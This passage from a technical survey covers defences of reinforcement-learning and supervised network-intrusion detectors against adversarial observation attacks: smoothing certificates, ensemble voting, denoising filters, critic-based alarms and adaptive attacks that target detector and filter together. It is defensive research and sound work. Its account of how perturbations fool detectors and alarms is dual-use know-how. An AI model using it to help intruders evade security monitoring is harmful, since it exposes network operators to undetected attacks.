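A total budget of ε spread evenly over 100 steps allows a change of only ε/√100, or ε/10, at each step. With ε = σ = 0.25, that is 0.025 per step. An attacker who can make a change of length 0.25 at every step has a total budget of 2.5, which is ten times σ, and the guarantee is then practically zero.

### Attackers who react to what the agent does

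Smoothing a single decision works because an attack shifts the distribution of noisy observations without changing its shape. Over several steps, the attacker can change the shape too. Suppose a defence agent isolates a machine at the first step only if the noise makes the alerts look worse. An attacker who sees whether the machine is still connected learns something about the noise, and can falsify the second observation only when that would help the attack. The second observation is then shifted in some episodes and not in others, depending on the noise at the first step. The joint distribution of the two noisy observations is no longer a shifted copy of the original, so the usual proof fails.

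That proof relies on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which describes the best way to tell two probability distributions apart. Smoothing uses it to find the outcome that a given shift would make least likely. Kumar and colleagues proved a version of the lemma for attackers who adapt. They first showed that choosing changes at random doesn't help the attacker, because at least one of the fixed plans the attacker could draw does as much harm.

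The rest of the proof works backwards from the end of the episode. Once the earlier steps have happened, only the attacker's final change remains, and because the noise is the same in every direction, its worst-case damage depends on how much budget is left and not on which features the attacker alters. The attacker could therefore have used the remaining budget one step earlier without lowering the worst-case damage. Repeating this argument moves the whole budget to a single feature at the first step, where the attacker has nothing to react to yet, so the formula for one shifted Gaussian applies.

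The proof considers the worst possible combination of agent and environment, so using the whole attack budget at the first step may not be the best attack on a real agent. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which an attack lowers the success rate to exactly the guaranteed level, so nobody can improve the formula without assuming something about the environment.

### From probabilities to an average return

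The same formula gives a bound on the average return, by applying it at many thresholds. Let r₁ < r₂ < … be the possible returns above zero, let r₀ = 0, and let pᵢ be the probability of a return of at least rᵢ without an attack. If returns are never negative, the average under attack is at least

Σᵢ (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) − ε/σ)

In an invented example, a defence agent scores 100 if it stops the intruder early, 50 if it loses some office computers, and 0 if it loses the critical server. With noise but no attack, these outcomes occur in 90%, 8% and 2% of episodes, so the average score is 94. At ε = σ, the guaranteed chance of scoring at least 50 is 85.4%, down from 98%, and the guaranteed chance of scoring 100 is 61.1%, down from 90%. The certified average is 50 × 0.854 + 50 × 0.611, or about 73.

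The defender has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of episodes. Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each certificate. For games with many possible scores, they used an inequality that covers all thresholds at once. At 95% confidence, it lowers every estimated probability by about 1.4 percentage points.

### Results in games and control tasks

Kumar and colleagues tested four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), driving a weak car up a hill (Mountain Car), and the Atari games Pong and Freeway. They used DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions, for Mountain Car and DQN for the others. On Cartpole and Pong, the certified average return of the smoothed agents was higher than the return undefended agents achieved under attack. This is a strong result because it compares the smoothed agents' worst case with the undefended agents' performance under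 an ordinary attack.

An attack on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the certificates allow. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificates are pessimistic or the attack was weak. A smoothed agent is hard to attack because the attacker has to choose a change to the observation before knowing what noise the agent will draw.

The Pong result is for a one-goal game, which takes about 100 steps. For a full game, played to 21 goals, the certificate was useless. The proof has to allow for an environment in which one early mistake ruins the rest of the episode, whereas a lost point in Pong barely affects the next one. A longer game also gives the attacker a larger total budget, but the agent can't tolerate any more noise than in a short one.

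A defence agent that handles a series of separate incidents would have the same problem. If the attacker has a budget of ε = σ in each of 100 incidents, the total budget is 10σ and a certificate for the whole series is worthless. Certifying one incident at a time keeps the 61% guarantee for each. This is valid only if every incident starts from conditions like those in the tests, which may not be the case if the agent failed to remove the previous intruder.

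The Atari games included some randomness in how the agent's actions took effect. Without it, an agent could memorise a winning sequence and ignore its observations, which would make it perfectly robust. A defence agent that restored every machine on a fixed timetable would also be immune to false alerts. A defence agent's certified return should therefore beat the return of a good timetable, because otherwise its observations add no guaranteed benefit.

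### CROP and ReCePS

Wu and colleagues proposed three bounds on the return as part of CROP, a method that also certifies single actions. They set a budget of ε for each step, so the total over H steps is ε√H.

One bound uses the fact that noise limits how quickly the average return can change as the observations change. The certified average is the noisy agent's average without an attack, minus

√(2/π) · (J_max − J_min) · ε√H / σ

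where J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest possible returns. For the invented agent, with a total budget equal to σ, this subtracts 80 from 94 and leaves 14. Policy smoothing guaranteed 73 because it uses the whole distribution of returns.

CROP's percentile bound is much tighter. It guarantees that the median return under attack is at least the Φ(−ε√H/σ) percentile of returns without an attack. If the total budget, ε√H, equals σ, this is the 16th percentile. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) object in *ReCePS* that CROP covers only attackers who do not adapt. That is a fair criticism of the original proof, but the percentile formula also follows from policy smoothing's theorem, so it holds for adaptive attackers too.

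The third method uses a tree search. At each state, it finds the actions that an attack within the budget could trigger, follows each one, and records the lowest return. This gives an absolute bound, which on Freeway often exactly matched the score under a PGD attack. On Pong, the bound was above zero only for small budgets. The method also requires a deterministic environment, so it cannot be used on a network with real users and an unpredictable intruder.

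Of the training methods Wu and colleagues compared, RADIAL had the strongest certified robustness on Freeway, and SA-DQN, the value-based relative of SA-PPO, had the strongest on Pong. Some agents that scored the same under attack had very different certificates.

ReCePS, from December 2023, bounds the average return directly. It solves a convex optimisation problem to find the lowest average return among all distributions of episodes within a certain statistical distance of the noisy ones. With other distances, it can certify L1 budgets or a limit on how many of the agent's actions an attacker replaces. Mu and colleagues tested it on Cartpole, Freeway and Mountain Car, using 10,000 episodes and 99% confidence. They report higher certified returns than policy smoothing for L2 budgets, mostly on Freeway, with a smaller advantage at higher noise levels.

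They attribute the improvement to better use of the distribution of returns, but that can't be the whole explanation. In a one-step game where the return falls steadily as the first noisy feature rises, a single attack can reach policy smoothing's bound at every threshold. A method that uses only the returns can then guarantee a higher average than policy smoothing does only by losing less to sampling error.

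Such a gain is possible. If all 10,000 episodes reach a certain return, then at 99% confidence and ε = 3σ, the inequality that covers all thresholds at once guarantees this return only 19% of the time, while an exact calculation for that one threshold gives 62%. ReCePS instead uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the full range of possible values, including those from disastrous episodes that never occurred in the sample. The reliability of its advantage therefore depends on the range that Mu and colleagues assumed.

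### CAMP: training for a larger certificate

The methods so far certify an agent that somebody has already trained, usually with the same noise it will face later. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, changed the training itself. Their method, CAMP, teaches a DQN agent to prefer its chosen action by a wide margin, so that noise and small attacks are less likely to change it. For a noisy observation x, it adds the loss

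λ · max(0, η − [Q(x, a₁) − Q(x, a₂)])

where a₁ and a₂ are the actions with the highest and second-highest estimated returns, η is the desired margin and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Adding this loss to ordinary training made the agent overestimate its returns, so CAMP trains two networks. A reference network learns the task in the usual way, and the deployed network imitates its choices while widening the margin. This roughly doubled the training time on most tasks.

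Wang and colleagues certified the agents with policy smoothing on Cartpole, a motorway driving task and three Atari games. CAMP's largest gain was on a version of Cartpole in which the agent sees its last five observations. With σ = 0.4, it doubled the certified return for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. CAMP also did clearly better on the driving task, but its gains on Atari were small.

CAMP performed about as well as ordinary DQN when there was no noise in training or testing. On the five-observation Cartpole task, its average return was 195.8 out of 200, compared with 199.5 for DQN. It won 91% of one-goal Pong games, compared with 90% for DQN, and both scored 4.0 on Freeway.

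Those figures don't include the performance a certified agent loses from the noise it needs in use, which can be large. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, adding noise with σ = 0.10 and taking a vote at each step cut the clean success rate to about 65% for every training method tested, including plain PPO. The researchers chose to deploy the agent without noise, so the certificate doesn't apply to the deployed agent.

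It is also unclear whether CAMP works for the reason given. Wang and colleagues recorded the smallest margin between the top two actions over 10,000 episodes of Cartpole. It was zero for ordinary training and at most 0.0002 for CAMP, which is tiny in a game worth 200 points. Any real improvement probably comes from wider margins in typical states, not in the worst ones. Their results for ordinary noise training also differed from those of Kumar and colleagues, possibly because the two studies used different software and pixel scaling. Certified returns from separate studies are therefore hard to compare.

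CAMP requires a finite set of actions, which a defence agent usually has. None of these studies adapts CAMP to an actor-critic agent, though widening the gap between the actor's two highest action probabilities would be a natural equivalent.

### Average return and missed intrusions

An agent can have a high certified return and still run a serious risk of missing an intrusion. The table shows several guarantees for the invented defence agent, calculated with a total budget of ε = σ and ignoring sampling error.

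| Quantity | Without an attack | Guaranteed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average return, CROP | 94 | at least 14 |
| Average return, policy smoothing | 94 | at least 73 |
| Median return | 100 | at least 100 |
| Risk-averse return, β = −0.05 | 68 | at least 35 |
| Probability of losing the server | 2% | at most 15% |

The median doesn't change, even though the attacker may be able to make the agent lose the server seven times as often. The average is little better as a guide. If a defender knew only that the average was at least 73, the agent could still be losing the server in 27% of episodes.

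The risk-averse return comes from *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, a 2026 extension of ReCePS. It replaces the average with

(1/β) · log E[exp(β · return)]

where a negative β gives more weight to bad episodes. For small β this is roughly the average return minus a penalty proportional to the variance. In tests on standard control tasks and a problem about when to replace a machine, agents trained to be risk-averse generally had higher certified bounds than those trained on the average, especially for large budgets. Too much risk aversion made the agents overcautious and lowered the bounds again.

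This is an improvement, but the result depends on β and on how many points the designer deducts for losing a server. Certifying the event itself is simpler. Policy smoothing's theorem applies to any outcome that either happens or doesn't, so the outcome can be "the intruder never reached the server" instead of a return above a threshold.

Even a very good agent gets a fairly modest guarantee this way. If it never loses the server in 10,000 noisy episodes, its true failure rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. Under attack, the bound rises to 0.75% at ε = σ, 25 times higher, and to 7.6% at ε = 2σ. Proving that an attacked agent almost never misses an intrusion would require many more episodes or much more noise.

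More noise is a problem when the observation consists of alerts. As with TCP flags, covering one flipped bit takes a budget of at least 1, even if it is the only false reading in the episode. With σ = 1, rounding a noisy bit to 0 or 1 gives the right value only 69% of the time. Covering ten flips at ε = σ requires a σ of about 3.2, which lowers that to 56%, barely better than a coin toss. An agent with memory can average its readings over time, but the intruder keeps moving while the agent collects them.

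A defender might want to discard noisy observations that no real network could produce and draw new ones. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that this can invalidate an ordinary smoothing certificate, because the share of noisy observations discarded can change when the attacker shifts the original observation. In one of the paper's examples, the usual formula certifies a radius of 0.19, but the decision changes at a distance of 0.10.

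Their analysis shows that correcting each noisy copy, for instance by rounding an alert to 0 or 1, does not harm the certificate. Discarding copies is also safe if the allowed set is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. Upper and lower limits on each feature form a convex set, but lists of whole numbers and most formulas linking rates to durations do not. For non-convex sets, the defender can count the discarded copies as votes for no label, which usually gives a smaller radius. Khilji and colleagues extend the theory to attackers who adapt over several steps, but they tested it only on images.

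A certificate also depends on how the intruder behaved when the defender estimated p. It covers false readings added to that behaviour, however the attacker times them, but not a change in the intruder's strategy. The MiniCAGE agents, for example, did far worse when the intruder moved first, even with no false readings. A defender would need a separate estimate of p for each kind of intruder, and a new strategy would still fall outside the guarantee.

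None of these certification studies reports a test on a cyber defence simulator. Such a test would need no new theory. The defender would run a trained agent through 10,000 noisy episodes against several kinds of intruder and count how often the agent lost the server.

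## Combining several detectors and filtering their inputs

The defences covered so far change how the actor trains or prove properties of its output. A team with a detector already in service can instead leave the actor unchanged and combine it with other detectors, or add a filter that checks and cleans each observation before it reaches the actor. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from supervised detectors, image classifiers, simulated robots and Atari games.

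### Voting rules

Suppose five detectors classify the same flow. With averaging, the system labels the flow malicious if the mean of the five actors' probabilities is above 0.5. With a majority vote, it uses the label that most detectors gave. An any-alarm rule labels the flow malicious if at least one detector does. The system can also choose one detector at random for each flow and use its label.

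Say an attack fools each detector 20% of the time, and each detector raises a false alarm on 1% of benign flows. If the detectors err independently, a majority vote misses the attack only when it fools at least three of them, which has a probability of

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

or 5.8%. If all five always err on the same flows, the vote adds nothing and the rate stays at 20%.

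| Rule | FNR, independent errors | FNR, shared errors | FPR, independent errors | FPR, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 5.8% | 20% | 0.001% | 1% |
| Any alarm | 0.03% | 20% | 4.9% | 1% |
| Random choice | 20% | 20% | 1% | 1% |

Real detectors fall somewhere between making fully independent errors and making identical ones. If they share their errors on half of the flows and err independently on the other half, the majority vote misses 12.9% of attacks. The any-alarm rule misses the fewest attacks, but it can raise almost five times as many false alarms as a single detector. It also helps an attacker who wants to flood the security team with false alarms, because fooling any one of the five detectors is enough to trigger one.

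Random choice helps against an attacker who reuses the same perturbation, a benefit the table doesn't show. Suppose a universal perturbation fools three of the five detectors. A majority vote then lets every manipulated flow through. With random choice, each flow has a 60% chance of passing, so an intrusion that needs ten flows to pass unnoticed succeeds only 0.6% of the time. Majority voting is better against an attacker who needs just one flow to pass and can retry freely. A change that fools two detectors never beats the vote, but it has a 92% chance of getting past a random choice within five attempts.

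Averaging uses more information than a vote, but it lets very confident detectors outweigh the others. If three detectors give "malicious" a probability of 0.55 and the attacker has pushed the other two down to 0.05, the mean is 0.35 and the flow passes, whereas a majority vote would have caught it.

An ensemble used for network defence can take the action with the most votes or the highest average probability among its members. But the members may follow different plans, so the action chosen at one step may undo an earlier one.

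### What kind of difference helps

An attacker with copies of all five detectors can search directly for one change that fools them all by using PGD to maximise the sum of their losses. To make this difficult, the detectors must respond to the same change in different ways.

For example, suppose two linear actors have weights (2.0, −1.5, 1.0) and (2.0, 1.5, 1.0). An L∞ attack can lower either actor's score by up to 4.5ε, as in the FGSM case. If the ensemble averages their scores, the weights become (2.0, 0, 1.0), and the attack can lower the average by at most 3ε. The second weight cancels because any change to that feature that lowers one actor's score raises the other's by the same amount.

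Giving each detector its own features can leave an ensemble no more robust than its members. Suppose one linear actor reads features 1 and 2 and another reads features 3 and 4, all with weights of 2. An L∞ attacker with budget ε can lower either actor's output by 4ε, and can lower their average by just as much because it can change all four features at once. An L2 attacker has to divide its budget among the features, so the largest drop is about 2.8ε for each actor but 2ε for their average. Separate features help most when the attacker cannot change some of them.

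Members can also use different learning algorithms, although no pairing of algorithms resisted transferred attacks well in the transfer tests on NSL-KDD. Another option is to train each member on different data or against a different attack. If each of five members resisted only the kind of attack it was trained against, the four that were fooled would outvote the fifth under majority voting, whereas a rule that raises an alarm when any member does would catch all five kinds.

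Researchers working on images have designed training losses that make ensemble members differ. Deng and Mu describe several such methods in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*. TRS penalises members whose loss gradients point in similar directions, the property that matters in the linear example. ADP encourages members to disagree about the wrong classes, and DVERGE trains each member to withstand attacks that exploit the others' weaknesses.

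### A theory of why two networks beat one

Deng and Mu also proved a theorem in 2023 about when an ensemble makes fewer errors than a single network. It concerns ambiguous pairs, meaning two nearby examples from different classes. Adversarial training flattens the loss around each example, so a robust network often gives both members of such a pair the same label and gets one wrong.

An invented pair shows how a second network can help. The table gives each network's probability of "malicious".

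| | Malicious flow | Benign flow |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.65 | 0.55 (wrong) |
| Network 2 | 0.45 (wrong) | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Each network misclassifies one flow, but their average classifies both correctly because the networks make different mistakes and are more confident when they are right. If both had made network 1's mistake, averaging would not have corrected it.

Under the theorem's confidence condition, for each example in a pair, the network must have at least a 42.5% probability of both labeling that example correctly with a score of at least 0.5 + 1/J and giving the other example that same label, which is wrong for it, with a score of at most 0.5 + 1/J. J is an adjustable number above 2 that also sets how close the examples in a pair must be. If the networks also meet limits on their weights and on the curvature of their loss, two combined networks make fewer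 errors on ambiguous pairs, on average, than one.

The theorem falls short of a security guarantee. It covers only two networks and does not model an attacker. It also compares averages over many possible networks and pairs, so a particular ensemble may do worse than a particular network. It does explain how an ensemble might recover some of the accuracy that adversarial training loses near the boundary between classes, which would help detect malicious flows that resemble ordinary ones.

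Deng and Mu used the theory to design a training method, iGAT. It attacks the whole ensemble, then trains one member further on each successful example, usually the member that already handles it best. They tested ensembles of eight networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. iGAT raised ADP's accuracy from 35.5% to 40.4% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and from 82.1% to 85.0% on clean images. Three other ensemble methods gained between 0.1 and 1.8 percentage points under AutoAttack.

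The rule for combining the members often mattered more than iGAT did. Deng and Mu compared averaging with a rule that takes the highest probability any member gives to each class. Under the second rule, the most confident member determines the prediction, so an attacker needs to make only one member very confident of the wrong answer. One ensemble's accuracy against AutoAttack was 15.3% with this rule and 37.0% with averaging. All the tests compared ensembles with other ensembles, so they don't show whether eight small networks beat one large network trained with the same amount of compute.

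### Ensembles of security detectors under attack

*CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) tests whether ensembles help in security. It covers 12 supervised detectors, 15 attacks and five datasets of network traffic, malware and spam. Three of the detectors are ensembles: one of neural networks, one of decision trees, and one that combines the two. For network traffic, the attacks change only the features an attacker can modify and recalculate any features that depend on them.

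The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on CICIDS2017, a traffic dataset. ZOO estimates gradients from the detector's outputs, while HopSkipJump uses only the labels the detector predicts. FGSM and BIM do not work on trees, which have no gradients. Attacks could change each feature by at most 0.05 (the L∞ budget), except for HopSkipJump, which was limited to a total absolute change of 1 across all features.

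| Detector | FGSM | BIM | ZOO | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99% | 98% | 2% | 77% |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 98% | 58% | 39% | 66% |
| Decision tree | – | – | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Random forest | – | – | 14% | 98% |
| Ensemble of trees | – | – | 51% | 99.7% |
| Mixed ensemble | – | – | 50% | 97% |
| Logistic regression | 6% | 6% | 3% | 40% |

The ensembles sometimes improved on single detectors, but none resisted every attack. Under ZOO, the neural ensemble did much worse than a single neural network. The ensemble's apparent improvement under BIM is probably not real, because PGD, which is nearly the same algorithm, succeeded 98% of the time with the same budget. A random forest is itself an ensemble of trees trained on different samples of the data, and HopSkipJump still succeeded against it almost every time.

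Logistic regression, a linear model, resisted most of these attacks better than any ensemble, but its F1 score was somewhat lower than that of the tree and mixed ensembles (0.91 compared with 0.98). JSMA still fooled it 98% of the time. That attack had the same kind of budget as HopSkipJump and could concentrate it on a few features.

Zhang and colleagues then let the attacker blend the perturbations from several attacks and adjust the mixture to the target. The blended attacks succeeded more than half the time against every ensemble. With four attacks to choose from, the attacker needed 19 attempts on CICIDS2017 to find a mixture that succeeded 99.5% of the time. Without access to the target, an attacker who built the perturbations on substitute detectors succeeded more than half the time on average.

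Their own defence, robust ensemble adversarial training, combines attacks instead of detectors. It trains one model on examples from six attacks and searches for the mixture that maximises the share of examples on which the model resists all six. On CICIDS2017, the model resisted at least 98% of each attack's examples. It resisted only 5% of JSMA's examples when all six attacks had equal weight in training, and only 4% when it was trained on the strongest attack for each example.

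Zhang and colleagues also report that the new model resists adaptive attacks, which mix several attacks together. But in all 12 combinations of dataset and training method, the adaptive attack had exactly the same result as the strongest of the six single attacks used in training. The test therefore provides little evidence of how the model would handle an attack outside those six.

No published study seems to have tested an ensemble of A2C or PPO detectors against observation attacks. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019) tests an actor-critic agent, A3C, and a value-based agent in network defence. It reports how many servers each agent preserved under attack, but it tests them separately rather than as an ensemble.

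### When a vote comes with a proof

A majority vote of five detectors defeats an attack that fools two or fewer of them, but a certificate requires proof that the attack cannot fool more. If three of the five are each certified to label every observation in B(x) malicious, the majority does so too. Under the any-alarm rule, one certified detector is enough. If the system instead picks one of the five at random, three certified detectors guarantee only a 60% chance of catching the flow.

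An ensemble that averages its detectors' outputs can be certified even when most of the detectors cannot be certified individually. Suppose interval bounds show that an attack cannot push the five detectors' probabilities of "malicious" below 0.80, 0.75, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35. Their mean then cannot fall below 0.55, so the attack cannot change the ensemble's label, although only two detectors have certificates. Bounding the whole ensemble as one large network may give a tighter bound, since the observation that is worst for one detector need not be worst for the others. Randomised smoothing also works on the whole ensemble, because it needs only the final label.

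Splitting the features among detectors can produce a certificate without analyzing the networks. If each detector reads its own features and the attacker can reach only two of five detectors, the attacker can reduce a unanimous vote to three against two but cannot reverse it. In general, the label is safe if it leads by more than twice the number of detectors the attacker can reach. Traffic features are hard to split because linked features, such as duration and packet rate, would all have to go to the same one or two detectors. The majority would then have to decide from features the attacker cannot change, a restriction that lowered the clean accuracy of Li's detectors.

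### Detecting and repairing false observations

A filter processes the observation before it reaches the actor. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) builds one from two variational autoencoders, networks that compress their input into a few randomly sampled numbers and then reconstruct it. Both have memory, so they can also use earlier observations.

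The detecting network learns to reconstruct observations from normal operation. It raises an alarm when its reconstruction x̂ differs too much from the observation x in any one feature:

maxᵢ |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| > threshold

The denoising network learns to turn attacked observations back into the originals. The actor receives the denoised version after an alarm and the unchanged observation otherwise. Xiong and colleagues made the training examples by attacking recorded observations, so they did not have to run a robot under attack. They also added a penalty like SA-PPO's, but applied it to the denoiser instead of the actor.

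They tested the filter on simulated robots against four kinds of attack, two of which had supplied the training examples. The table shows PPO agents' lowest average score across the four attacks, with ATLA's agents for comparison, and the share of the clean score that remained after adding the filter.

| Robot | PPO alone | PPO with filter | ATLA | Clean score kept with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
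| Hopper | 217 | 2,615 | 1,761 | 100% |
| Walker | −38 | 1,393 | 1,430 | 99% |
| HalfCheetah | 274 | 3,765 | 4,617 | 95% |
| Ant | −351 | 1,042 | 3,765 | 97% |
| Humanoid | 396 | 1,695 | 2,719 | 97% |

The filter helped a great deal and reduced clean performance only slightly. Xiong and colleagues call the result comparable with ATLA because their worst-case score was higher in five of ten comparisons. Four of those five involved agents trained with TD3, whereas ATLA uses PPO, a different actor-critic algorithm. Among the PPO agents, the filter scored higher than ATLA only on Hopper.

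Applying this design to network defence raises a problem that does not arise with robots. Manipulation is a reasonable explanation for abnormal readings from a robot's sensors, but abnormal observations on a computer network may be accurate signs of an intruder. A filter trained only on quiet periods could replace real alerts with data that looks normal. An intruder might trigger the alarm on purpose so that the filter removes the evidence. The training data therefore need to include real intrusions, and the system should keep the original observation and show any disagreement to a person.

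### Purification with a diffusion model

Merzouk tested a filter on network traffic in the last study of his thesis. It uses a diffusion model to clean every observation, so it does not have to decide which ones are suspicious. The filter first adds noise in t small steps, which together give

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · z

where z is standard Gaussian noise and ᾱₜ shrinks from 1 towards 0 as t grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise one step at a time. The noise should drown the attacker's small change while leaving enough of the flow's structure to reconstruct. The result goes to the detector, which in this study was a supervised neural network.

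On UNSW-NB15, the detector was 86% accurate on clean records but only 2% accurate on records altered by FGSM with ε = 0.03. Filtering the records through 44 steps of noise and reconstruction raised accuracy on the attacked records to 78% but lowered accuracy on clean records to 80%. Adding the noise more gradually raised accuracy on attacked records to 81%.

After about 90 noise steps, the detector was almost equally accurate on clean and attacked records, but both accuracies were falling because the noise had begun to destroy the differences between benign and malicious traffic.

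The filter also worked against attacks other than FGSM, although Merzouk had not trained it on any attack. The table gives the highest accuracy after purification and the number of steps that achieved it.

| Attack | UNSW-NB15 | NSL-KDD |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 81.3%, 15 steps | 80.4%, 9 steps |
| JSMA | 80.2%, 23 steps | 79.8%, 19 steps |
| BIM | 78.2%, 46 steps | 78.4%, 44 steps |
| FGSM | 77.9%, 46 steps | 78.4%, 54 steps |
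| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 73.9%, 17 steps | 75.8%, 26 steps |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because Merzouk chose the number of steps separately for each attack after seeing the results, whereas a defender has to choose one setting in advance. He suggests that the best noise variance, 1 − ᾱₜ, is close to ε, but his other results don't support this as a rule. When ε rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the best variance on UNSW-NB15 only doubled, from about 0.018 to 0.037. The more gradual schedule that did best on that dataset used a variance of only about 0.004 against an attack with ε = 0.03.

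The study also reports accuracy but not the FNR or FPR. An accuracy of 2% means the attack altered benign records as well as malicious ones, so a defender cannot tell from the results how many disguised attacks would still get through.

Like randomised smoothing, purification adds Gaussian noise before classifying, but classifying a single purified copy provides no robustness certificate. A defender could obtain a certificate by purifying many noisy copies of each flow and taking a vote over their classifications. At 46 steps of the standard schedule, the noise is equivalent to σ = 0.16, so 1,000 unanimous votes would certify an L2 radius of about 0.39. This would require about 46,000 runs of the diffusion network per flow.

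### Alarms from the critic

An actor-critic detector comes with a second network that normally sits idle after training. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Techniques to Detect Perturbation Attacks with an Actor-Critic Framework*, an Intel patent, keep the critic running and use it as an alarm. At each step, it gives a score sₜ to the observation and the action together, and the system reports an attack when

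|sₜ − sₜ₋₁| > threshold

Scores should stay high and steady in normal operation and fluctuate when an attack makes the actor behave badly. To set the threshold, the designers run the system with and without attacks. They use the highest normal value if it is no greater than the average value under attack. Otherwise, they use the normal average plus one to two standard deviations.

They tested the alarm on a simulated racing car under FGSM with ε = 0.005. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen attacked case higher than a randomly chosen normal one, was 92%. The patent compares this with 39% for a "random" case. Guessing would give 50%, so "random" may instead refer to the random-noise attack that the patent also describes. If so, the alarm failed to detect that attack.

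A detector with an AUC of 92% can still raise many false alarms. If normal fluctuations follow a bell curve, a threshold two standard deviations above the average is exceeded at 2.3% of steps. The car's simulator takes a step about every 0.2 seconds, so a false alarm would sound about every nine seconds. A defence agent would have about two false alarms in an average episode of 100 steps.

In the patent's example, the alarm came several steps after the attack, which makes sense because the critic receives the same false observation as the actor. If the actor picks a good action for the situation in that observation, the critic's scores stay normal. They start to jump when the car's real position deteriorates and later observations reveal it. The alarm therefore seems to detect the damage more than the manipulation, which is a serious limitation if the damage is a lost server.

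An intruder on a network could also change the scores gradually. If the alarm sounds at a jump of more than 5, seven steps of about 4.3 each would raise the critic's estimate from −40 to −10 without setting it off. A real intrusion could lower the estimate suddenly and set off the alarm even if the observations are not manipulated. The method makes little sense for a flow detector, because consecutive flows are unrelated and the scores jump anyway. The critic would be a better check on a defence agent if it read data from a source the attacker could not alter, such as logs from a separate sensor.

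### Alarms from the shape of the loss

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, detect manipulated observations by looking for traces of the attacker's search. An attack such as Carlini-Wagner searches near the original observation for a point where the loss for the attacker's chosen action is low. It tends to stop where no small step would lower that loss much, so the loss should not curve steeply downwards there. Ordinary observations have not gone through such a search, so there is no reason to expect them to lie at such a point.

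The test takes a small step η based on the sign of the loss gradient and compares the actual change in the loss with the change that the gradient predicts:

L(x) = J(x + η) − J(x) − ∇ₓJ(x) · η

Here J uses the agent's own preferred action as the label. The defender records the mean and standard deviation of L during normal operation, then flags any observation whose L is too many standard deviations from the mean. This takes one gradient calculation and two runs of the agent's network, and needs no examples of attacks.

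Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen evaluated the test on a value-based agent in seven Atari games, with the threshold set for 1% false alarms. It detected at least 99% of FGSM observations in every game and between 71% and 99% of Carlini-Wagner ones. When the attacker also tried to keep L low, the detection rate for Carlini-Wagner fell to between 38% and 85%. This also made the attack less effective, and they considered only versions that lost at most 10% of their impact.

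The calculation would also work on an actor's probabilities, although nobody seems to have tried it on a flow detector. A universal perturbation might be harder to catch this way, because an individual manipulated flow need not be the result of a search.

### Attacking the filter as well

Adding a filter gives the attacker more to defeat, but it does not put the actor out of reach. If the filter repairs observations, the attacker can treat the filter and the actor as one longer network and attack them together. If it raises alarms, the attacker can add a second term to the loss:

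maximise J_actor(x′) + λ · J_alarm(x′), with x′ in B(x)

where J_alarm is high when the filter considers x′ normal. Xiong and colleagues tried both against their own filter. The largest further drop in the score was 28%, which they regard as reasonable robustness. But in 23 of the 40 tests the agent scored higher against the informed attacker than against the uninformed one, once by 63%. An informed attacker could simply have repeated the old attack, so these searches clearly fell short of the best attack. The 28% is therefore not a limit on what an attacker who knows the filter could do.

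*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) trained six alarm networks to recognise PGD examples on each of two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house numbers. All of them had an AUC of 1.00 on ordinary PGD attacks. When the attack also targeted the alarm, the average AUC fell to about 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and nearly zero on SVHN. An AUC of zero means the alarm rated every attacked image as less suspicious than every clean one. When the alarm's threshold allowed 5% false alarms, the attack fooled both the classifier and the alarm in about 85% of attempts on CIFAR-10 and 98% on SVHN.

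Lapid and colleagues then applied adversarial training to the alarm network, leaving the classifier unchanged. Each training batch contained clean images and images altered to fool both networks. The attack was designed so that progress against one network did not undo progress against the other. After this training, the average AUC under the combined attacks was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on SVHN, and the attacker's success rate fell to 2% or less. The alarms also worked with classifiers that were not used in their training.

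Keeping the classifier fixed preserves its clean accuracy, which is attractive for a detector that already works well. But protection then depends entirely on the alarm, since PGD alone reduced the unprotected classifiers' accuracy to 6% or less. All the attacks in the final test followed gradients, like the one used in training. Lapid and colleagues observed that the attacker's loss stopped improving after a few steps and took this as a sign of robustness. The loss would also stop improving if training had merely made the alarm's gradients useless, and an attack that needs only labels, such as HopSkipJump, might then still succeed.

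## Testing the defended detector against an attacker who knows the defence

The alarm networks of Lapid and colleagues withstood attacks that follow gradients, but so did many defences that later failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers from one machine learning conference. Seven relied on making the classifier's gradients useless to an attacker. Attacks designed to get around this defeated six completely and one partly. Adversarial training with PGD did not rely on making gradients useless, and its classifier kept 47% accuracy under attack.

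An adaptive attack is one designed for the specific defence being tested. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider tests without one nearly useless, because researchers tuned existing attacks on earlier defences and these may not work properly against a new one.

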